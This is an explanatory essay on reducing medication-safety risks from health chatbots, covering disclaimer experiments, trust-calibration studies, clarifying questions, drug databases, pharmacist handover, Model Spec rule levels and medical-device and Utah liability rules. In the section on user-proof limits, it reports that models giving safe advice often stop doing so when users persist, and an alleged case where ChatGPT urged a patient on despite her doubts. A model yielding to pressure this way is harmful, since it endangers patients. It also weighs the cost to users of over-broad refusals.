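*Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) tested two safeguards for voice assistants. One was a spoken disclaimer that the information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor". The other had the assistant repeat the question so that people could hear whether it had understood.

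In spring 2020, 32 adults each read out four questions about medicines to four simulated assistants, which a researcher controlled. The questions and replies came from the team's 2018 experiment, and all the advice was harmful. For example, someone with a headache who takes a blood thinner heard a list of painkillers that included aspirin and Advil (ibuprofen). The assistants repeated two of each person's questions correctly and garbled the other two with real Siri mistakes, such as "a bad smell" for "asthma". Each person heard the disclaimer after one correctly repeated question and one garbled question.

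The percentages below are calculated from the published counts, with 64 answers in each group.

| What participants said they would do | With the safeguard as intended | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Contact a health professional | Disclaimer: 19 (30%) | No disclaimer: 4 (6%) |
| Follow the harmful advice | Correct repetition: 33 (52%) | Garbled repetition: 21 (33%) |
| Look for more information | Correct repetition: 17 (27%) | Garbled repetition: 26 (41%) |

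The disclaimer made people nearly five times as likely to say they would contact a professional, but in 45 of the 64 cases with a disclaimer they still chose something else. Across all 128 cases, people said they would follow the harmful advice in 54. The published results don't show how many of those 54 came after a disclaimer, so the disclaimer may have done little to stop people from following the advice.

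Repeating a question correctly seems to have made people more willing to follow bad advice. The evidence is weaker than the reported P value of .04 suggests, because a chi-square of 3.1 gives that value only in a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test gives about .08. The interviews support the finding, however, because participants said that being heard correctly gave them confidence in the answer. Today's chatbots rarely garble a question, so repeating it would usually reassure people without testing the advice. Stating the assistant's assumptions would be more useful. For example, if it said it assumed the user takes no other medicines, someone on warfarin could correct it.

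Some participants found the disclaimer obvious or thought the company was using it to protect itself. Some said they would stop taking it seriously if it followed every answer. One trusted the assistant more because "real companies always have a disclaimer", so a warning can work as an authority cue. The experiment can't show how quickly a disclaimer loses its effect, because each person heard only two. It also recorded only what people said they would do about someone else's problem.

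### The decline of disclaimers

Developers have largely dropped written disclaimers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and early 2025 500 common health questions, three times each. They counted answers in which the model wrote that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

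Disclaimers were already rare in answers about medicines. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and interactions. The four models from 2025 included none in their 1,200 answers about medicines (each model answered 100 questions three times).

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. An answer that told someone on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen and ring a pharmacist would have counted as having no disclaimer, though it would be much safer than a wrong answer with one. The researchers used the models through APIs, so they did not see the fixed notices that apps display. Their results show that one kind of sentence has disappeared, but not that all forms of caution have declined.

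One proposal is to put a disclaimer in every medical answer, worded to match how serious the question is. Bickmore and colleagues would use disclaimers only when someone seems likely to act on the advice. The second approach looks better for medicines, because a warning that appears only on risky questions is harder to ignore. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" among the improvements to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. That could make the remaining warnings easier to notice, provided the company removes the right caveats.

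### Explaining the risks in more detail

A short notice such as "AI can make mistakes" doesn't specify which mistakes to expect. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested a fuller explanation on 500 US adults. A control group of 116 saw only the short notice, at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one risk and explaining what was wrong in an example conversation. Some groups' cards covered AI in general and others' covered AI in health, and some groups also read how language models work. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations and rated their trust in AI for health information.

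Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 in the control group and 2.73 among those who had read the cards. The effect size, called Cohen's d, is this difference divided by the typical spread of individual ratings:

(2.73 − 3.13) ÷ 0.90 ≈ −0.44.

This matches the published figure of −0.45 apart from rounding. The minus sign means that the cards lowered trust. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the control group has about a 62% chance of trusting AI more than a random person who read the cards, compared with 50% if the cards had no effect. The effect is moderate, and the two groups' ratings overlap a great deal. Cards about health lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones did. Explaining how the models work made no clear difference.

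The cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Their confidence averaged 3.85, against 3.97 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. In written comments, many people said they would be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

The average stayed flat, but the cards affected people differently. In the control group, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt surest about when to use them. The cards brought their trust and confidence closer to those of better-informed people, and raised confidence only among the better informed. Losing some confidence may be an improvement for someone who had been too sure, though Zhou and colleagues treated higher confidence as success in their hypothesis. They did not ask anyone to tell right answers from wrong ones, so they can't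 show whether the cards improved anyone's decisions.

### Why less trust is not calibrated trust

A general warning can make people reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, which lowers trust without calibrating it. Suppose an assistant gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. The invented percentages below show how lowering trust differs from calibrating it.

| | Correct answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Gap |
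|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% (810) | 60% (60) | 30 points |
| General warning | 70% (630) | 40% (40) | 30 points |
| Warning that exposes errors | 90% (810) | 40% (40) | 50 points |

The general warning stops people from following 20 wrong answers but also 180 correct ones. It does more good than harm only if following a wrong answer is, on average, more than nine times (180 ÷ 20) as bad as ignoring a correct one.

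A warning that makes people distrust both good and bad AI advice could easily do more good than harm when the question is about taking a painkiller with warfarin, because ignoring good advice may mean an untreated headache, while following bad advice may mean a serious bleed. But if the correct answer is to go to the emergency department, ignoring it could be fatal, and the same warning could do more harm than good. The warning also does less harm if people who distrust an answer ring a pharmacist instead of ignoring it.

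### Asking first

An assistant that asks what other medicines a person takes can avoid giving the wrong answer. The best measured effect is from Google's Fitbit trial, where assistants that interviewed people were 28% more accurate at diagnosis than one that let the user lead the conversation. The trial did not test whether people chose medicines more safely, so the size of the benefit for medication questions is unknown.

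The order probably matters as much as the questions. An assistant that recommends ibuprofen and then asks about blood thinners relies on the user to read to the end, and people in another Google study often overlooked questions scattered through a long reply. Bickmore and colleagues suggest that before giving medical advice, an assistant could also ask why someone wants it and what they intend to do with it. They didn't test this, but it might have exposed the danger in the bromide case.

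### Using drug databases

An assistant can draw on official drug information in two ways. The language model can search drug labels and write an answer from what it finds, or a separate program can look up the user's medicines in a database of known interactions. The second method always gives the same warning for the same pair of drugs, but it can't check a medicine that nobody has mentioned.

The medical students in Lyell's prescribing experiment provide a rough idea of how good such a checker has to be. They missed 49.1% of dangerous medicines without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts, and 77.8% when the software failed to flag the danger. If the software catches a share q of the dangers, the students would miss

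8.3q + 77.8(1 − q) per cent.

This error rate is below 49.1% when q is greater than about 0.41. On these figures, a checker that caught half of the dangers would still reduce errors slightly, to about 43%. The calculation assumes that people rely on a poor checker as much as on a good one, and it leaves out false alarms. The students also knew far more than most patients, who might not recognise a dangerous drug without an alert.

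The benefit of adding search to a chatbot is harder to measure. The clinical tools in the NOHARM benchmark all searched medical sources and had the lowest rates of severe error, but they also differed from general chatbots in other ways. An assistant can cite a good drug site and still give wrong information, as Copilot did in 2023 when it gave outdated kidney limits for metformin. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI began offering healthcare versions of its models, some of which can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and return citations. These versions are for developers who build their own products, and the announcement gives no measured reduction in errors.

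### Showing uncertainty

In a review of earlier research, Zhou and colleagues report that showing how confident an AI is can calibrate trust and reduce overreliance. Explanations, by contrast, often make people rely on an AI more without helping them spot its mistakes. Forcing people to think before they accept an answer, highlighting uncertain phrases, and withholding a direct answer can all reduce overreliance, though the effects vary with the task and the user.

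Hedged wording alone may not be enough, since people in Denecke and Gabarron's study were no less likely to believe a wrong answer when it was worded tentatively. Confidence scores can also mislead. An assistant with no information about the user's other medicines could justifiably report 99% confidence in the correct adult dose of ibuprofen, yet that dose could put a user who takes warfarin in hospital. A condition such as "only if you don't take a blood thinner" would be more informative, since users can check it against the medicines they have at home.

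### Handing over to a pharmacist

A handover targets the user's decision whether to check advice before acting on it. The assistant could offer to call a pharmacist and pass on the question with a list of the user's medicines, which would make the advice easier to check. Bickmore's experiment gives some indication of how many people might accept. After a one-sentence disclaimer that offered no phone number, people said they would contact a professional in almost a third of cases, and the effort may have put others off. There is no good measurement yet of how many medication errors a handover from a consumer chatbot would prevent.

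Transferring users to pharmacists would take many staff, but it is not impossible. If ChatGPT transferred 1% of the 40 million people who ask it about health each day, pharmacists would get 400,000 calls a day. At five minutes each, these would take about 33,000 hours, or the full shifts of more than 4,000 pharmacists. Many of the calls would come at night, when people turn to AI because everything else is closed. The assistant would also have to choose the right 1%. It could start with questions about stopping a prescription and about medicines with narrow safety margins, such as warfarin and insulin, but it would miss people who didn't mention taking one of these medicines.

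### Limits the user cannot override

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The February 2025 version included the rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this rule among those with developer-level authority. Regulated advice normally requires a licence. Explaining what an epilepsy drug does is information, while telling a particular patient how to come off it is much closer to regulated advice.

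A rule's level of authority determines who can switch it off. According to OpenAI, the levels since September 2025 have been, from highest to lowest, Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. A user therefore can't remove a developer-level rule by asking, but a company that builds its own product on the model can. Only root-level rules hold in every conversation.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 18 August 2026, clarifying how models should handle false premises, such as the belief that acetaminophen and Tylenol are different drugs, and adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In its summary, OpenAI mentions no change to the rule on regulated advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the revised text "philosophically and practically similar" to an older version.

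Models don't always follow the document, so moving a rule to the root level would not be enough. OpenAI would also have to train the model to obey the rule and test whether it did. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models and found that GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, and less often with the rule on regulated advice. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT, so the figure is out of date.

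OpenAI's terms of use also restrict users, barring them from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. The restriction may help the company in court, but it doesn't change what the assistant tells someone who asks about ibuprofen.

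The argument for a root-level limit on changing medication is that a limit users can talk the model out of will fail the people who most need it. Someone who badly wants to stop a drug is likely to keep asking, and models that give safe advice at first often stop doing so when the user persists. Wan's family alleges that ChatGPT urged her on when she had doubts. Naheed Ali, a Miami physician, recommends a similar limit for users themselves. In *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), he advises them to talk to a professional before stopping a medicine, doubling it or changing the dose because of something AI suggested.

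In December 2025, OpenAI added stricter principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse to take part in "any efforts to conceal harm". Extending that rule to adults would cover advice to hide a dose change from a doctor. It would be hard to object to, because nobody needs help with concealment to get medical information.

The main objection to refusal is that it harms people who have nowhere else to go, such as those who can't pay for a doctor's visit. Someone who can't afford the next refill will have to stop taking the medication anyway, and if the assistant refuses to discuss it, they may stop abruptly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives wide access to AI as a core reason for having the Model Spec.

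Sometimes stopping a medicine is the right advice. The US prescribing information for lamotrigine, the drug Wan took, tells doctors that patients should ordinarily stop it at the first sign of a rash unless the drug is clearly not the cause, because the rash can become life-threatening. An assistant that could never tell anyone to stop a medicine would have to withhold this advice.

These objections rule out a ban on discussing changes to medication, but most of them would not rule out a narrower limit. Under that limit, the assistant would not write a personal plan for reducing or stopping a prescribed drug without a professional, however often the user asked. It would still explain the danger of stopping suddenly, describe the symptoms that need urgent care, and help the user find free or cheap advice. Someone with nobody to call might still be worse off than if the assistant had given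 them a sound plan. It is unknown how many such people there are compared with the number the limit would protect.

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) already describes a way to do this. When following an instruction could cause harm, the model may refuse or give a "safe completion", in which it helps with whatever part of the request it can answer safely.

### When a health chatbot is a medical device

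Makers of medical devices must show that their products are safe before selling them, and riskier products get more outside scrutiny. In the US, the UK and the EU, whether software counts as a device depends mainly on its intended purpose. The same answer about warfarin could therefore come from a regulated device or an unregulated chatbot, depending largely on how the company presents the product.

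US law defines a device as a product intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other purposes. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports medical decisions, but only if it is for health professionals who can independently review the basis of its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. An app marketed as telling people which painkiller is safe with their prescriptions would therefore probably be a device, though the FDA can choose not to enforce its rules on products it considers low-risk. Makers of general chatbots have a good argument that their products are not devices, because they offer them for everything from recipes to computer code. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which supports the same argument for a product much closer to medicine.

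Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whether software counts as a medical device also depends first on the manufacturer's stated purpose. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the French trade association Snitem and Philips France, that software is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The case concerned an older law and software for prescribers, but someone on warfarin needs the same checks from an assistant. Under the current regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs a certificate from an independent body, and the requirements are strictest where a wrong decision could kill.

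Great Britain uses a similar test of purpose under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. The regulations are based on the EU's earlier rules, which put much software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products. Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules.

Regulating products by their intended purpose makes sense for a thermometer, which has one use, but it can benefit companies that are vague about what their chatbots are for. A company that builds and advertises a careful drug interaction checker has to pay to comply with regulations, while a company whose general chatbot answers the same questions less carefully may not. A disclaimer can help a company argue that it never intended medical use, although regulators can also consider how the company promotes the product and what the product does.

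### Utah's draft on responsibility

A draft policy from Utah instead starts from what a system does. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted it on 24 November 2026 for the Legislature's 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of clinical AI.

| Class | What the system does | Main condition |
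|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis | A licensed provider decides before any clinical action |
| Directive | Acts before a provider reviews the action | An approved written protocol and an agreement with the state |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | An agreement with the state |

Meaningful review requires a licensed provider to evaluate each output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, with the power to change or reject it. Checking only a sample of outputs doesn't meet this standard, and neither does releasing them unless someone objects. Nor does review by a clinician who has too many outputs or too little time, such as a pharmacist who approves hundreds of chatbot answers an hour.

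The agreements are temporary contracts that can relax penalties while the state audits a product. One already covers Doctronic, a company piloting an AI that renews prescriptions. Under the draft, no agreement could waive malpractice liability.

Whoever controls a system that acts before review would count as a health care provider, and patients could sue them for malpractice. That includes the developer and anyone else with the practical ability to configure or disable the system. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them without proving how much of the harm each had caused. For example, if a developer and a clinic both controlled a system that caused $1 million of harm, the patient could recover the full $1 million from either.

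A clinician who acts on a wrong output would gain a legal presumption of having met the standard of care if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient could rebut this by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught it. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer.

This could encourage clinicians to defer to AI even when it is wrong, because they may expect protection if they follow it and jurors may already punish those who ignore it. Nonalgorithmic cites a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Without AI in the case, 56.3% sided with the patient. That share rose to 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, but fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. The draft tries to limit the incentive to defer by stating that neither using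 AI nor declining to use it is in itself a breach of the standard of care.

It is less clear how far the draft would apply to an ordinary chatbot used at home. When ChatGPT recommends ibuprofen, no clinician reviews the answer, so it resembles the autonomous systems the draft describes. But OpenAI could argue that it provides information and the user makes the decision. If a court disagreed, OpenAI would be liable for a dangerous recommendation much as a clinic would, giving it a strong financial reason to have ChatGPT ask about blood thinners before recommending ibuprofen.
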